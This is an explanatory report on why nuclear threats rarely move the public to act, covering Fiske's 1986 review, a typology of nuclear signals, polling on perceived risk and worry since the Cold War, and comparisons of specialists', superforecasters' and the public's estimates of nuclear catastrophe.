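# Why nuclear threats rarely move the public to act, and how public and expert reactions differ

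## What counts as a nuclear threat, and what would a response to it look like?

Nine states held about 12,300 nuclear weapons in 2025 (Kause, Fischer and colleagues, *People's Responses to Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). Pollsters and psychologists have asked people about these weapons since 1945, and the answers have stayed much the same. People say that a nuclear war would be horrific and that they would not survive it, but they seldom worry about it and hardly any do anything about it.

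The social psychologist Susan Fiske (1986) reviewed more than 50 studies of this pattern in *Adult Beliefs, Feelings, and Actions Regarding Nuclear War*. She began by comparing the possibility of nuclear war to cancer, and the average American citizen to a friend who has the disease and has reason to think she has a one-third chance of dying from it. The friend understands the diagnosis, but her death stays hypothetical to her. She reports fear if asked, but most of the time she doesn't think about it. She believes that nothing she does can change her odds. She seeks no support, joins no organisation and goes on with her normal life. Some people call her brave and adaptable, while others say she is denying reality.

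Fiske got the odds by combining two survey answers. Respondents in Pittsburgh put the chance of a nuclear war in their lifetimes at one in three on average, and most Americans rated their own chance of surviving one as poor. So the number is a guess by the people at risk, whereas a cancer patient usually gets her odds from a doctor who has examined her. The patient can also accept treatment on her own, but no one can prevent a nuclear war alone. Fiske partly allowed for this by having the friend in her comparison believe she is powerless, though it matters a great deal whether that belief is correct.

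### Threats, warnings and accidents

The usual justification for keeping nuclear weapons is deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation. Strategists also speak of deterrence by denial, which means persuading an attacker that the attack will fail or won't be worth it. Lecture notes from Nuclear Policy 101 (2025) distinguish both from compellence, which means pushing an adversary to do something he otherwise would not, and is substantially harder. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Is Deterrence?*, deterrence works only if the retaliation would outweigh what the attacker hopes to gain and the attacker believes it will come. Lauren Sukin and Samuel Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, break that belief into capability (having the weapons and the means to deliver them) and resolve (a leader's willingness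 to use them).

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) defined a threat as a declaration that you will do something if the other party misbehaves, even though you would plainly prefer not to do it when the time came. This makes resolve hard to show. He suggested the word "warning" for cases where the speaker would want to follow through anyway. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would call them anyway. If he says that he will shoot, he is making a threat. Schelling's other example was a man who says that he will blow up both himself and you unless you close the window. You know that he won't, unless he has somehow left himself no choice. A threat of nuclear retaliation between two well-armed states looks a lot like this one, so people can reasonably wonder whether it is a bluff.

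Newspapers mostly use "nuclear threat" more loosely than this. A nuclear signal, the broader term, is any statement, exercise, alert or deployment that a government intends as a reminder that it might use nuclear weapons. George Perkovich (2026), in *How to Assess Nuclear ‘Threats’ in the Twenty-First Century*, prefers the word "manipulation" and sorts the frightening ones into four kinds.

| Kind | What it is | Example |
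|---|---|---|
| Allusion | Words that recall a state's nuclear weapons without conveying a specific or imminent threat | Donald Trump's tweet to Kim Jong Un in January 2018 that his own nuclear button was bigger and worked |
| Gesture | A move involving nuclear forces that the state wants others to detect | Emmanuel Macron's order in March 2022 sending two more nuclear-armed French submarines to sea |
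| Preparation | Practical steps towards deploying the weapons and perhaps using them soon | Crews loading nuclear cruise missiles onto B-52 bombers and keeping the bombers in the air (a hypothetical case) |
| Expressed threat | An official statement, with gestures or preparations behind it, that nuclear use may be imminent unless an adversary complies | Vladimir Putin's speech of 21 September 2022, as Russian forces were losing ground in Ukraine |

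Kinds of nuclear threat are harder to tell apart in a crisis than in theory. A state that raises the alert level of its missiles may be preparing to fire them, trying to frighten an opponent, or protecting the missiles from a first strike, and an observer abroad may see the same activity in each case.

The number of nuclear threats therefore depends on who is counting. The broadcaster Voice of America reported 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and December 2024. Perkovich finds one in the Ukraine war that went beyond allusion, in September and October 2022. Counts of earlier American threats also differ. McGeorge Bundy, a former US national security adviser, wrote that the United States made no nuclear threats between 1962 and 1984. The political scientist Richard Betts counted any official suggestion that nuclear weapons might be used if a dispute ended badly, and found at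 least five American cases, including ones in 1973 and 1980.

States rarely direct the demands in a nuclear threat at ordinary people, but they often intend the public to hear it. On 19 February 2022, days before the invasion of Ukraine, Putin attended an exercise of Russia's strategic forces. Camera crews filmed it from many angles and European media showed it widely, which suggests to Perkovich that it was mainly meant to sway European opinion. Macron, by contrast, made no announcement about his submarines, which he meant Russian officials to notice. The public can react only to the signals that reach it, and these may not be the most serious ones. Peace Research Center Prague's *Chronological tracing of nuclear signalling between Russia and NATO during Ukraine war* (2025), a joint study with the German institute SWP, covers autumn 2021 to January 2025. From 452 coded statements, the center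 concluded that Russia concentrated on making the risk feel larger, while Western governments stressed deterrence, restraint and de-escalation.

Some nuclear dangers involve no message. On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the North American air defence command, falsely showed 1,400 Soviet missiles on their way. US bomber and missile forces went on full alert and the emergency command aircraft took off (Kimball 2019). Three more malfunctions followed within months, and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* traces the false warnings of 1979 and 1980 to computer tests and worn-out chips. A misread signal falls between a signal and an accident. In 1983, NATO changed the procedures of its annual Able Archer exercise, and the Soviet Union readied its nuclear forces because it feared the exercise was cover for a real attack.

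Believing that every leader is bluffing is no reason to feel safe from an accidental launch caused by a faulty chip. Perkovich thinks nuclear use is more likely to follow deliberate steps than an accident, with rising alert levels and a demand that somebody has to meet. But he also says that forces able to launch within minutes are inherently dangerous because machines and people make errors.

### Beliefs, feelings and actions

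Fiske used a distinction from social psychology to divide people's responses into beliefs, feelings and actions. Beliefs cover how likely and how bad people think a nuclear war would be, and whether they expect to survive it. Feelings cover how much they worry and what else they feel about it. On most subjects, people's beliefs, feelings and actions roughly agree, but on nuclear war Fiske found a wide gap between their bleak beliefs and their mild, infrequent worry and near-total lack of action.

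Kause and colleagues, including Fiske, still use the division into beliefs, feelings and actions, and add knowledge, such as whether a person can identify the countries that have nuclear weapons. They give examples of questionnaire items for each category. For beliefs, respondents rate the probability of a full-scale nuclear war within ten years on a scale from 0 to 10. For feelings, they rate their worry from "not at all" to "very", or say how often talk of nuclear destruction gives them a knot in the stomach. For actions, they report how many times in the past four years they signed a petition or steered a conversation towards nuclear weapons.

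The distinction between acting on a nuclear threat and having thoughts or feelings about it is not always clear. One action scale counts time spent thinking about the threat. Researchers have also disagreed about how to classify support for a policy. Some count favouring a nuclear freeze (a halt to building more weapons) as a kind of action, while Fiske grouped it with feelings. Fiske's choice seems better, since people can agree with a pollster without effort or commitment.

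A person can respond to a nuclear threat through political activity or survival activity, a distinction Fiske made. Survival activity means building a shelter, storing food and water or planning an evacuation, and one could add moving away from a likely target. Political activity ranges from voting, writing to a representative, donating and signing petitions to joining a campaign or marching. Governments can, for example, change alert levels, negotiate treaties and fund civil defence. Somebody who does none of these things may still have looked for information or talked to a friend, and a survey limited to protests will miss this.

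Salience, which is how often and how readily a subject comes to mind, helps to explain who acts. Fiske reported that antinuclear activists thought about nuclear war for several minutes a day, whereas most people hardly thought about it at all. Salience strengthens whatever response a person was already inclined to make, so the same news report may lead one viewer to attend an antinuclear meeting and another to buy tinned food.

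Efficacy is the belief that an action would work and that one can take it. The friend with cancer has neither salience nor efficacy. Political efficacy is the narrower belief that citizens can influence their government. In the studies Fiske reviewed, activists and survivalists each had confidence only in the kind of action they took. Activists thought people could prevent a nuclear war but not survive one, while survivalists, who stocked shelters, thought people could survive a nuclear war but not prevent one.

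Research on this subject is limited given its importance. Kause and colleagues searched for peer-reviewed articles in English published between 1987 and January 2024 and found 256 that met their criteria. Only 57 used samples representative of the general population. Ten used a validated scale to measure action and eight used one to measure feelings, and people don't always report their own behaviour accurately. Most of the articles date from either the end of the Cold War or after 2020, with two decades of little research in between, and few examine how the war in Ukraine affected public opinion. The search excluded raw poll data, so there is more evidence about beliefs than these counts suggest.

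### Who the experts are

The term "experts" covers people who know quite different things. Strategists study how states coerce one another, and many have advised governments. Intelligence officials see evidence that nobody else sees. In the autumn of 2022, US officials judged a Russian nuclear threat credible based on secret sources that they have still not described, so outside scholars could not check them.

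Regional specialists know the leaders and the history of a particular conflict. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, Trump said his administration had stopped what could have been "a bad nuclear war". Analysts from both countries, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, concluded that neither side had made a nuclear threat or thought the other had.

Professional forecasters estimate how likely events are and track how accurate their estimates turn out to be. The best of them, called superforecasters, have a record of unusually accurate predictions in forecasting tournaments. They may know less about missiles than a strategist does, but they have more practice at estimating probabilities. Disarmament scientists, many of them physicists, study what nuclear weapons do and how states could get rid of them, and they often campaign for disarmament as well.

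These groups can disagree without being careless, because they are often answering different questions. One group might be judging whether Putin was about to use a nuclear weapon in October 2022, while another is judging whether the world's arsenals will cause a catastrophe this century. Psychologists have done little to compare the groups. Only eight of the 256 articles that Kause and colleagues found studied experts of any kind, including US military policymakers, members of parliament and workers at weapons plants.

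### The episodes

Much of the evidence on public and expert reactions clusters around a few dates.

- October 1962: the Cuban Missile Crisis, a confrontation between the United States and the Soviet Union over Soviet missiles in Cuba.
- 1979 to 1980: false warnings of Soviet missile attack at NORAD.
- Early 1980s: the campaign for a mutual nuclear freeze, and in November 1983 the American television film *The Day After*, about a nuclear war and its aftermath.
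- January 2018: Trump's "nuclear button" tweet to Kim Jong Un.
- February 2022: Russia invades Ukraine, and announces a high alert for its deterrent forces on 27 February.
- September 2022: Putin says that Russia will use all available weapon systems to defend its territory, adding "This is not a bluff".
- June 2024: Putin says that Russia could use nuclear weapons if its sovereignty or territory came under threat.
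- May 2025: armed conflict between India and Pakistan.
- 5 February 2026: New START expires, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic weapons, as MP-IDSA's *The Unravelling of the Global Nuclear Order* records.
- April 2026: Trump uses apocalyptic language towards Iran, which some observers take as an implied nuclear threat.

### Is doing nothing a mistake?

Fiske warned her colleagues against assuming that people ought to be doing more about nuclear war and then looking for whatever is stopping them. People who work on nuclear war tend to suppose that everyone else shares their sense of urgency, which psychologists call the false consensus bias, and then conclude that a calm public must be suppressing its fear. The public may simply be thinking about other things.

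She defends the ordinary citizen partly on the grounds that one person's activity hardly makes a difference. Some analysts hold that even public opinion as a whole rarely changes foreign policy, because leaders respond mainly to the geopolitical situation. Some add that the public is not competent to judge such matters anyway. If all this is right, people who expect to die in a nuclear war and carry on regardless "are not irrational", because they have little chance of affecting whether it happens, however large the disaster would be.

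Fiske expected many of her readers to resist this argument, and some psychiatrists had already described the public's calm as a serious mental health problem. When a danger is this large, even a small chance of reducing it could be worth a lot of effort. The argument's premises are also open to doubt. Fiske wrote that no one really knows whether citizen action helps to prevent nuclear war, and that the matter "is not an empirical question". Calling it non-empirical goes too far. Nobody can rerun the Cold War without its protesters, but researchers can still examine whether governments changed course under public pressure and what they said about it at the time.

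A woman who decides that her letter to Congress will not change the risk of war is very probably right. But if several million people reason the same way and don't write, a government that might have listened to them hears nothing, even though none of them was wrong about their own letter.

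## How likely do ordinary people think nuclear war is, and how much do they worry?

Fiske concluded from several surveys that Americans in the early 1980s thought nuclear war was unlikely in the near future but a serious possibility over a lifetime. In a 1983 Gallup poll, about a quarter of respondents called nuclear war within ten years very unlikely, a quarter fairly unlikely and a quarter fairly likely. The rest called it very likely or had no opinion. The average estimate of the chance of nuclear war over a lifetime was one in two in Chicago and one in three in Pittsburgh.

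These answers are more consistent than they may seem. Suppose a woman expects to live another 40 years and thinks the chance of a nuclear war is the same every year. If the yearly chance is p, the cumulative risk, or the chance of at least one war in n years, is 1 − (1 − p)^n. A one-in-three chance over 40 years is therefore about 1% a year, and only about 10% over ten years. The Chicago estimate comes to about 16% over ten years. Someone who holds either view can honestly tell Gallup that a nuclear war in the next decade is unlikely.

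### The Cold War profile

People's estimates had been somewhat higher in the 1950s. In 1954 the average American put the chance of another world war at 50/50, and most people assumed such a war would be nuclear. Otherwise Fiske found little change over four decades, even though weapons became far more powerful and delivery times much shorter. The answers also varied surprisingly little with age, sex, race, education, income or political ideology.

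Expectations of survival were the exception. About 40% of Americans rated their chances as poor in the 1950s, and about 70% did by the early 1980s. In the early 1950s, 68% thought the military would protect them completely or at least prevent heavy damage. Respondents then talked about panic, food shortages and broken transport after an attack. By the 1980s, they had mostly stopped describing life after a nuclear war because they didn't expect to survive it. They were probably right to become more pessimistic, given how much the arsenals had grown.

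People imagined nuclear war in vague terms. One respondent in Fiske's own telephone survey said, "Nobody left. We'll just all be blown up." Abstract descriptions like this were about twice as common as concrete ones, such as burning buildings or people screaming, and respondents spoke more of ruined cities than of dead and injured people. Survivors of Hiroshima, by contrast, talk almost entirely about human suffering. Fiske acknowledged that a short telephone interview may encourage vague answers.

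Most people named fear, terror or sadness when an interviewer asked how nuclear war made them feel, even though they seldom worried about it. Women sometimes reported more anxiety than men, and students more than their parents, though women and students may only have been more willing to admit it. Some psychiatrists and psychologists found much deeper dread in long clinical interviews. Fiske doubted that these patients were typical and noted that nobody had yet interviewed a representative sample this way.

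People who thought nuclear war was likely did not always worry much about it. Hamilton, Chavez and Keilin, whose unpublished study Fiske cited, sorted people by their general outlook on nuclear war. The "romanticists" trusted in human goodness to prevent it and worried little. The "hedonists" thought it highly probable and took this as a reason to enjoy themselves now, but reported only moderate worry. The "disarmists" thought and worried about it most. Survivalists also expected a war but said they weren't worried. Convincing more people that nuclear war is probable may therefore not frighten them much, let alone get them to act.

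Most Americans (77%) favoured a mutual freeze on nuclear weapons, but they did not want the United States to freeze alone. Support varied little by age, sex, income or education. Hardly any of them acted on this view, but as Fiske noted, most people do almost nothing political beyond voting, whatever the issue.

### Recent estimates of likelihood

Pollsters have returned to the subject since Russia invaded Ukraine. Verasight's *Nuclear war within three years seems unlikely to half of Americans* (2024) asked, "In your opinion, how likely is a nuclear war in the next 3 years?" In autumn 2025, YouGov asked Americans a narrower question, whether their own country would get into a nuclear war. *Western countries see World War III coming* (Ross, 2026) reported on a Politico poll of five countries, which asked about the use of a nuclear weapon in any war.

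| Poll | When and who | Event and period | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup, cited by Fiske | 1983, Americans | Nuclear war within 10 years | Between 25% and 50% | About 50% |
| Verasight | 1–11 October 2024, 1,000 US adults | Nuclear war within 3 years | 32% | 50% |
| YouGov | 30 October–2 November 2025, 1,148 US adult citizens | The US gets into a nuclear war within 10 years | 46% | 37% |
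| Politico, reported by Ross | 6–9 February 2026, 10,289 adults in the US, Canada, Britain, France and Germany | Someone uses a nuclear weapon in a war within 5 years | At least a third in the US, Canada, Britain and France | – |

YouGov asked about the narrowest event of the three recent polls, since a war can go nuclear without the United States and a country can use one weapon without starting a nuclear war. Yet it got the highest share of "likely" answers, probably mainly because it asked about a ten-year period. Xinhua's *Fear for major war grows sharply as imminent global risk* (2026) describes a United Nations survey in which 36% of respondents expected a large-scale war within one year and 76% of the same respondents expected one within seven. The 1,300 respondents came from governments, business, civil society and the UN, and the question was not specifically about nuclear war, but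 the difference suggests how much the time horizon can affect a result.

The headline figure also depends on whether "don't know" answers are counted. In the Verasight poll, 19% chose "don't know", and excluding them raises the share saying "likely" from 32% to 39%. The same adjustment raises YouGov's figure from 46% to 55%. A newspaper could therefore use the YouGov poll to report accurately either that most Americans with an opinion expect a nuclear war within ten years or that most Americans do not say they expect one.

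Americans seem more pessimistic about nuclear war now than in 1983. About half of Gallup's respondents that year called nuclear war within ten years unlikely, compared with 37% in YouGov's more recent poll. This is modest evidence, because the pollsters recruited respondents in different ways and may have worded the question differently.

Party now matters too, which it scarcely did in the surveys Fiske reviewed. Among Democrats, 57% told YouGov that a nuclear war involving the United States was likely, compared with 37% of Republicans. In the same poll, 88% of Democrats but only 8% of Republicans had little or no confidence in Donald Trump's ability to make good decisions about nuclear weapons. Some Democrats may really think that a president they distrust makes war more likely, while others may be using the question to express their opinion of him, and the poll can't separate the two.

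### Why "46% say likely" is not a 46% chance

People easily confuse the share of respondents who call nuclear war likely with the probability those respondents would give it, because both are percentages. A poll counts the people who think the chance is high enough to call "likely", and each respondent decides how high that is. If every American put the chance of nuclear war at 60%, all of them could answer "likely" and the poll would show 100%. If they all put it at 40%, the poll might show 0%.

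Estimating the average probability people have in mind requires knowing what they mean by their answers. If YouGov's "likely" group meant a 60% chance and its "not likely" group meant 5%, the average among people with an opinion would be about 35%. But some people may call a one-in-four chance of nuclear war "likely" because that seems high for such a terrible event. If the whole "likely" group meant 25%, the same poll result would imply an average of only 16%.

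Even journalists who have the full results can misread them. Ross writes that Americans see a third world war as more likely than not within the next five years. This is based on 46% of Americans calling such a war likely or very likely, presumably more than called it unlikely. Which answer was more popular doesn't show whether the typical American puts the chance above half.

The Pittsburgh and Chicago surveys avoided this problem by asking for a number, as academic researchers sometimes do. Superforecasters and other specialists also give numbers, so their estimates can be compared with the Pittsburgh average but not with YouGov's 46%. However, a person who has no idea may say "fifty-fifty" and mean only that it could go either way. The Chicago average of one half may include some of these answers.

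How puzzling the public's inaction is depends a good deal on how literally people mean "likely". Taken literally, it means a chance of more than 50%. Over ten years, that implies a risk of at least 7% a year, if the risk is constant, and about a 94% chance of nuclear war over 40 years. Anyone who sincerely believed this would be far more pessimistic than the people of Pittsburgh in the 1980s, and their calm would be very hard to explain. Their calm is much less puzzling if they mean only that nuclear war is a real possibility. None of these polls included a follow-up question to establish which meaning people intended.

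### How much people worry now

Worry about nuclear war rose after Russia invaded Ukraine and may have eased a little since. According to Re: Russia, a website that publishes analysis of Russia, the share of Americans who worried that Russia could launch a nuclear strike on the United States rose from 60% in 2021 to 71% in 2022. In YouGov's polling, concern about personally experiencing a nuclear war fell from 69% in March 2022 to 65% in autumn 2025, but that drop is no larger than the poll's margin of error.

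The polling centre AP-NORC, run by the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago, asked more detailed questions. It surveyed 1,082 adults in March 2022 for *Concerns about nuclear weapons* (2022) and 1,133 in February 2026 for AP-NORC (2026). Both times it asked how "personally concerned" people were about Russia using nuclear weapons against each of four targets.

| Target | Extremely or very concerned, 2022 | Extremely or very concerned, 2026 | At least somewhat concerned, 2022 | At least somewhat concerned, 2026 |
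|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | 61% | 43% | 87% | 78% |
| Other countries in Europe | 50% | 32% | 81% | 70% |
| The United States | 45% | 36% | 75% | 71% |
| Where you live | 31% | 26% | 57% | 57% |

Concern about Ukraine and the rest of Europe fell sharply. The share of respondents who were most worried about an attack on their own area fell by five points, but the share who were at least somewhat concerned did not fall. Evidently, some people moved from strong to mild concern, and few stopped being concerned altogether.

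AP-NORC also asked whether the war had made it more likely that someone would use nuclear weapons anywhere in the world. The share who said it had fell from 71% in 2022 to 49% in 2026, mostly matched by a rise in the share who thought it had made no difference. The question's wording also changed, from "Russia's invasion of Ukraine" to "the war between Russia and Ukraine". This might account for some of the fall, though 22 points is a lot for a change of a few words. People could also reasonably have revised their opinion after four years of war in which Russia had not used a nuclear weapon.

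Much of the apparent disagreement between pollsters comes from their answer scales. In February 2026, the survey behind Issues & Insights' *2/3 Of U.S. Voters 'Concerned' About Nuclear War* asked how concerned Americans were about "the risk of nuclear conflict involving the United States, Russia, or China". It found 27% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned, a total of 62%, which the headline rounds up to two-thirds. AP-NORC's figure for concern about Russia attacking the United States was 36% that month, but its scale has an extra "extremely concerned" option at the top, and its headline figure excludes people who were "somewhat" concerned. Including them raises the figure to 71%, higher than in the first survey.

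Wording can also matter within a single poll. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 52% of respondents were extremely or very concerned that Russia's nuclear programme posed "a direct threat to the United States", but only 36% of the same people were that concerned about Russia using nuclear weapons against the country. They may have had good reason to answer differently, since someone can see the weapons as a threat without expecting Russia to use them. But a journalist could cite the same poll to show that half the country was very worried, or only a third.

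None of these questions measures how often people worry, the measure on which Fiske found the public so calm. Someone who rarely thinks about nuclear war can still truthfully say that it concerns them. YouGov came closest to measuring this when it asked whether people had considered what they would do in a nuclear attack on their country. 52% had not and 37% had. Since 65% were concerned about experiencing a nuclear war, at least one American in six was concerned but had never considered what to do, and the real number is probably higher. People aged 45 and over, who are old enough to remember at least the end of the Cold War, were more likely to have considered it than younger adults (42% against 31%).

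### What people say without a prompt

Open questions, which offer no list of answers, can show what is on people's minds. On 10–12 October, The Economist/YouGov (2026) asked 1,403 registered US voters: "What do you think is the most important problem facing the U.S. today?" Inflation came first with 22%, followed by presidential leadership (14%), the economy (12%), political polarisation (9%) and immigration (8%). Foreign policy got 6%. The pollsters sorted the replies into categories, and nuclear war did not have its own. Voters who mentioned it were most likely counted under foreign policy or "other" (2%), so they are unlikely to have exceeded about 8% of the sample and were probably far fewer.

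Schuman, Ludwig and Krosnick were already studying this pattern during the Cold War, in *The perceived threat of nuclear war, salience and open questions* (1986). FrameWorks Institute's *An Unthinkable Problem from a Bygone Era* (2016) described nuclear weapons as ranking exceptionally low among Americans' concerns. In *Elite-Public Gaps on Nuclear Weapons* (2025), Logan names low salience and low knowledge as the two features that distinguish public attitudes to nuclear weapons from those of national security elites.

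The open question also has limits. Each voter can give only one answer, and the question is about the country's problems today, whereas a nuclear war might happen later. A voter who is afraid of nuclear war may still say inflation, because she pays for groceries every week. So the result does not prove that the 65% who told YouGov they were concerned were making it up.

The open question is probably better, though, for predicting what people will do. Activists in the 1980s held much the same opinions as everybody else, but the subject was far more on their minds, and a closed question can't identify such people. In AP-NORC's 2026 poll, 88% said that international cooperation to stop the spread of nuclear weapons should be a high or moderate priority for the government. Respondents could call everything on the list a priority, and 82% also wanted to strengthen missile defence.

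In the Politico poll, majorities in Britain, France, Germany and Canada wanted their countries to spend more on defence. When the pollsters mentioned that the money might have to come from borrowing, taxes or other services, only 28% in France and 24% in Germany were in favour, down from 40% and 37% a year before. Meanwhile, the share who expected a world war within five years had risen from 30% to 43% in Britain and from 38% to 46% in the United States. Some of those who opposed the spending may think that more weapons make war more likely, so this is not a clean test of how much people would give up to be safer. But it does suggest that support for defence spending may shrink when people are reminded how it might be funded.

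### Beyond the United States

Germans were the only people in the Politico poll who on balance thought a world war unlikely within five years. People further east had more immediate grounds for alarm. Sukin and Lanoszka (2022), in *Poll*, described "a palpable, renewed nuclear fear" in a survey of Russia's neighbours in the April after the invasion. Romania was by then spending millions on emergency production of iodine pills, which protect the thyroid gland from some radiation. People there also had to think about dangers other than a nuclear attack, because Russian troops had attacked the Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant and started a fire.

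The independent Levada Center asked Russians about their views of war. Berls reports in *Most Russians Don't Take Talk of Nuclear War Seriously* that Levada's sociologist Aleksey Levinson interpreted the answers to mean that only a minority still had the strong fear of nuclear war common in the Soviet Union, and that most people treated talk of a military conflict with the West as a kind of game or sport. Russians may also be careful about what they tell a stranger on such a subject.

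The broadest recent survey, which Ipsos (2026) published on 24 November, covered 30 countries, but its headline findings include nothing on nuclear weapons. In the survey, 81% of people said the world had become more dangerous over the past year, and 64% expected another major conflict involving global powers within 25 years. People worried more about disinformation than about armed conflict. Expecting a great-power conflict doesn't necessarily mean expecting nuclear war, although most Americans during the Cold War assumed that one would lead to the other.

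Academic studies don't fill the gap. Kause and colleagues found that most samples came from the United States, followed by Britain, Australia, Canada and Germany. Only a few articles used samples from Russia, China, Morocco or Brazil. The team searched only in English and may have missed local work, but there is still very little evidence of how people feel in some of the places where a nuclear war could begin.

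### How good is the evidence?

Kause and colleagues screened 18,505 search results to arrive at their 256 articles, and most of the research they found was small and scattered. The articles contain 309 studies with 643,803 participants, but 284,012 of these participants (44%) come from one analysis of votes in American referendums on a nuclear freeze. More of the articles studied students (27%) than used representative samples (22%). Fiske's earlier review found students more distressed about nuclear war than their parents, so results from students may overstate how much the public worries.

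Only four studies, about 2%, were preregistered, meaning that the researchers published their hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting data. This makes it harder to try many analyses and report only the one that worked. Most of the articles were written before preregistration became common, so the low number reflects the age of the research more than the honesty of the researchers. Even so, there is reason to be cautious about any single surprising finding.

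The studies are difficult to compare because their questions differ. Some questions cover the next ten years, others 20 or 30 years or a lifetime, and some specify no period. The event may be a nuclear war anywhere, a war involving the United States or Australia, or a Russian attack. Only 22 articles measured beliefs with a validated scale, meaning one that researchers had checked to see whether it measures what it is supposed to. Averaging across all these studies would mix answers to different questions, as would averaging the YouGov, Verasight and Politico results.

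Another weakness is the U-shaped timing of the articles, with a long lull after the Cold War. Researchers seem to have responded to events a few years late and moved on when the danger appeared to pass. Other global risks have been studied much more. Kause and colleagues compared their total with published counts for other subjects and found about five times as many articles on emotions and climate change over 15 years, and nearly ten times as many on the psychology of COVID-19 over two years.

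One survey, the University of Oklahoma's national security survey, continued through most of the quiet period. It began in 1993 and has run every year since 2005, except from 2012 to 2014. Each round polls about 2,000 American adults on subjects including the risk of nuclear war. Because each round samples new people, the results can show whether the public as a whole has become more worried, but not whether particular people have changed their minds. In *What does the American public think about US nuclear weapons policy?*, Peach uses the survey to study policy preferences and finds that average support for a ban on nuclear tests is between 5 and 6 on a seven-point scale.

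Around the time that series began, Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke (1994) surveyed 1,301 members of the American public for *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment*. Most thought the end of the Cold War had made nuclear war more likely, as did most of the scientists surveyed separately. The number of warheads in the world was falling fast, but respondents may have been thinking of weapons spreading to new countries or to terrorists, which would be a fair reason to worry. In 2025, 52% of Americans told YouGov that the chance of nuclear war was greater than ten years before, and only 9% said it was smaller. That view is more plausible this time, with a war in Ukraine and arms control treaties lapsing. But majorities have said the danger was growing both when arsenals were shrinking and when treaties were collapsing, so public opinion is a poor guide to whether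 it is growing.

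## How do expert estimates compare with the public's?

When researchers ask the public and nuclear specialists the same questions about the chance of nuclear war, the public usually gives the higher number. People who work on nuclear weapons often see themselves as alarmed experts trying to wake a complacent public, but the two groups' estimates don't fit that picture.

### The same question to three groups

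In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace* (2024), Williams, Karger and colleagues asked how likely it is that nuclear weapons will kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, a century after Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The median estimate was 5% among nuclear specialists, 1% among superforecasters and 10% among members of the public.

The team emailed 514 specialists and advertised through professional organisations. Of the 239 who registered, 171 had enough experience (five years in relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree), and 110 finished the first survey in spring 2024. The 41 superforecasters had beaten experts and intelligence analysts in earlier tournaments. The experts and superforecasters typically spent nine hours on this survey and a second one about policies. The 401 members of the public answered a shorter version for $20 a survey. They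 had joined earlier studies through Facebook adverts aimed at people interested in global news and geopolitics, so they probably followed world affairs more closely than most people.

The three groups' estimates overlapped a good deal. The middle half of the specialists gave answers between 1% and 18.5%, and the middle half of the public between 1% and 35%. A quarter of the public put the chance of a catastrophe at 1% or less, no higher than the typical superforecaster did, while a quarter of the specialists put it at 18.5% or more. A journalist could therefore find an alarmed expert as easily as a calm one.

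Participants who gave high estimates pointed to tension between nuclear powers, the spread of nuclear weapons and the collapse of arms control. Those who gave low estimates stressed that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, that most leaders are rational, and that killing 10 million people would probably take attacks on major cities. Specialists and superforecasters did not differ significantly in their views on whether deterrence is fragile or whether a first strike would lead to retaliation. Their fivefold disagreement about the risk must therefore come mostly from other sources, perhaps from how they turn such views into numbers.

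The Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run this study, had already held an Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. In it, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on various subjects debated their forecasts in teams and then revised them. About 480 college graduates answered some of the same questions in a separate survey, without debate. For 2030 and later, the graduates' median forecasts were higher than the nuclear specialists' on all three nuclear questions, and the superforecasters' were the lowest of any group. Five experts on threats to humanity in general gave higher estimates than the graduates on the question about a single use of a nuclear weapon.

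The gap between graduates and superforecasters was proportionally widest for the most extreme outcome, human extinction. The graduates put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 2%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.074%. For the chance that a single use of a nuclear weapon would kill more than 1,000 people by 2030, the figures were 7% and 4%. Rounding may explain part of the gap on extinction. The graduates' median was 1% for both 2030 and 2050, which suggests that many of them picked the smallest whole number above zero.

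In an older comparison, from 1997, 11 nuclear experts put the chance of nuclear weapons being used in combat within 50 years at 29%, and 23 laypeople put it at 30%, according to Williams and colleagues. The groups were tiny, but their estimates also give no sign that the public thinks nuclear war is less likely than experts do.

### Putting the estimates on one scale

A 5% chance by 2045 and a 20% chance within ten years are easier to compare as yearly rates. If P is the chance over n years and the risk is the same every year, the yearly chance is 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). The specialists' forecast covered just under 21 years, so their 5% is about 0.25% a year, or one in 400. The public's 10% is about 0.5% a year, and the superforecasters' 1% is about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

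Dividing by the number of years gives almost the same results here only because the chances are small. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin put the chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year at 20%, though he said it could be 10%. Multiplying 20% by ten would give an impossible 200% for the decade. A blogger at Arms Control Wonk (2007) compounded the 20% correctly and got nearly 90%, but thought Garwin's figure was about ten times too high.

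An estimate depends as much on the event it covers as on the period. "Any use" of a nuclear weapon includes a terrorist bomb in a distant city as well as a war that kills millions. Someone who puts the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world at 10%, and thinks one in four such attacks would hit their own country, should put the chance of an attack at home at 2.5%.

In *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses*, US Senator Richard Lugar (2005) asked security experts how likely a nuclear attack "somewhere in the world" was in the next ten years, and their answers averaged 29.2%. A paper by Pinker from the same year, which Johns Hopkins APL (2024) quotes, mistakenly presented this as the experts' estimate for an attack on the United States.

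The table below gives median answers, with approximate yearly rates in brackets. The row on 10 million deaths comes from Williams and colleagues, and the other rows come from the 2022 tournament. Only 13 nuclear specialists in the tournament answered the questions about extinction and mass death, and only four answered the question about 1,000 deaths.

| Event | By | Specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
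|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single use kills more than 1,000 people | 2030 | 4.5% (0.6%) | 4% (0.5%) | 7% (0.9%) |
| More than 10 million people die within five years | 2045 | 5% (0.25%) | 1% (0.05%) | 10% (0.5%) |
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years | 2050 | 3.4% (0.12%) | 1.8% (0.07%) | 6% (0.2%) |
| Extinction, or fewer than 5,000 people left | 2100 | 0.55% (0.007%) | 0.074% (0.001%) | 2% (0.03%) |

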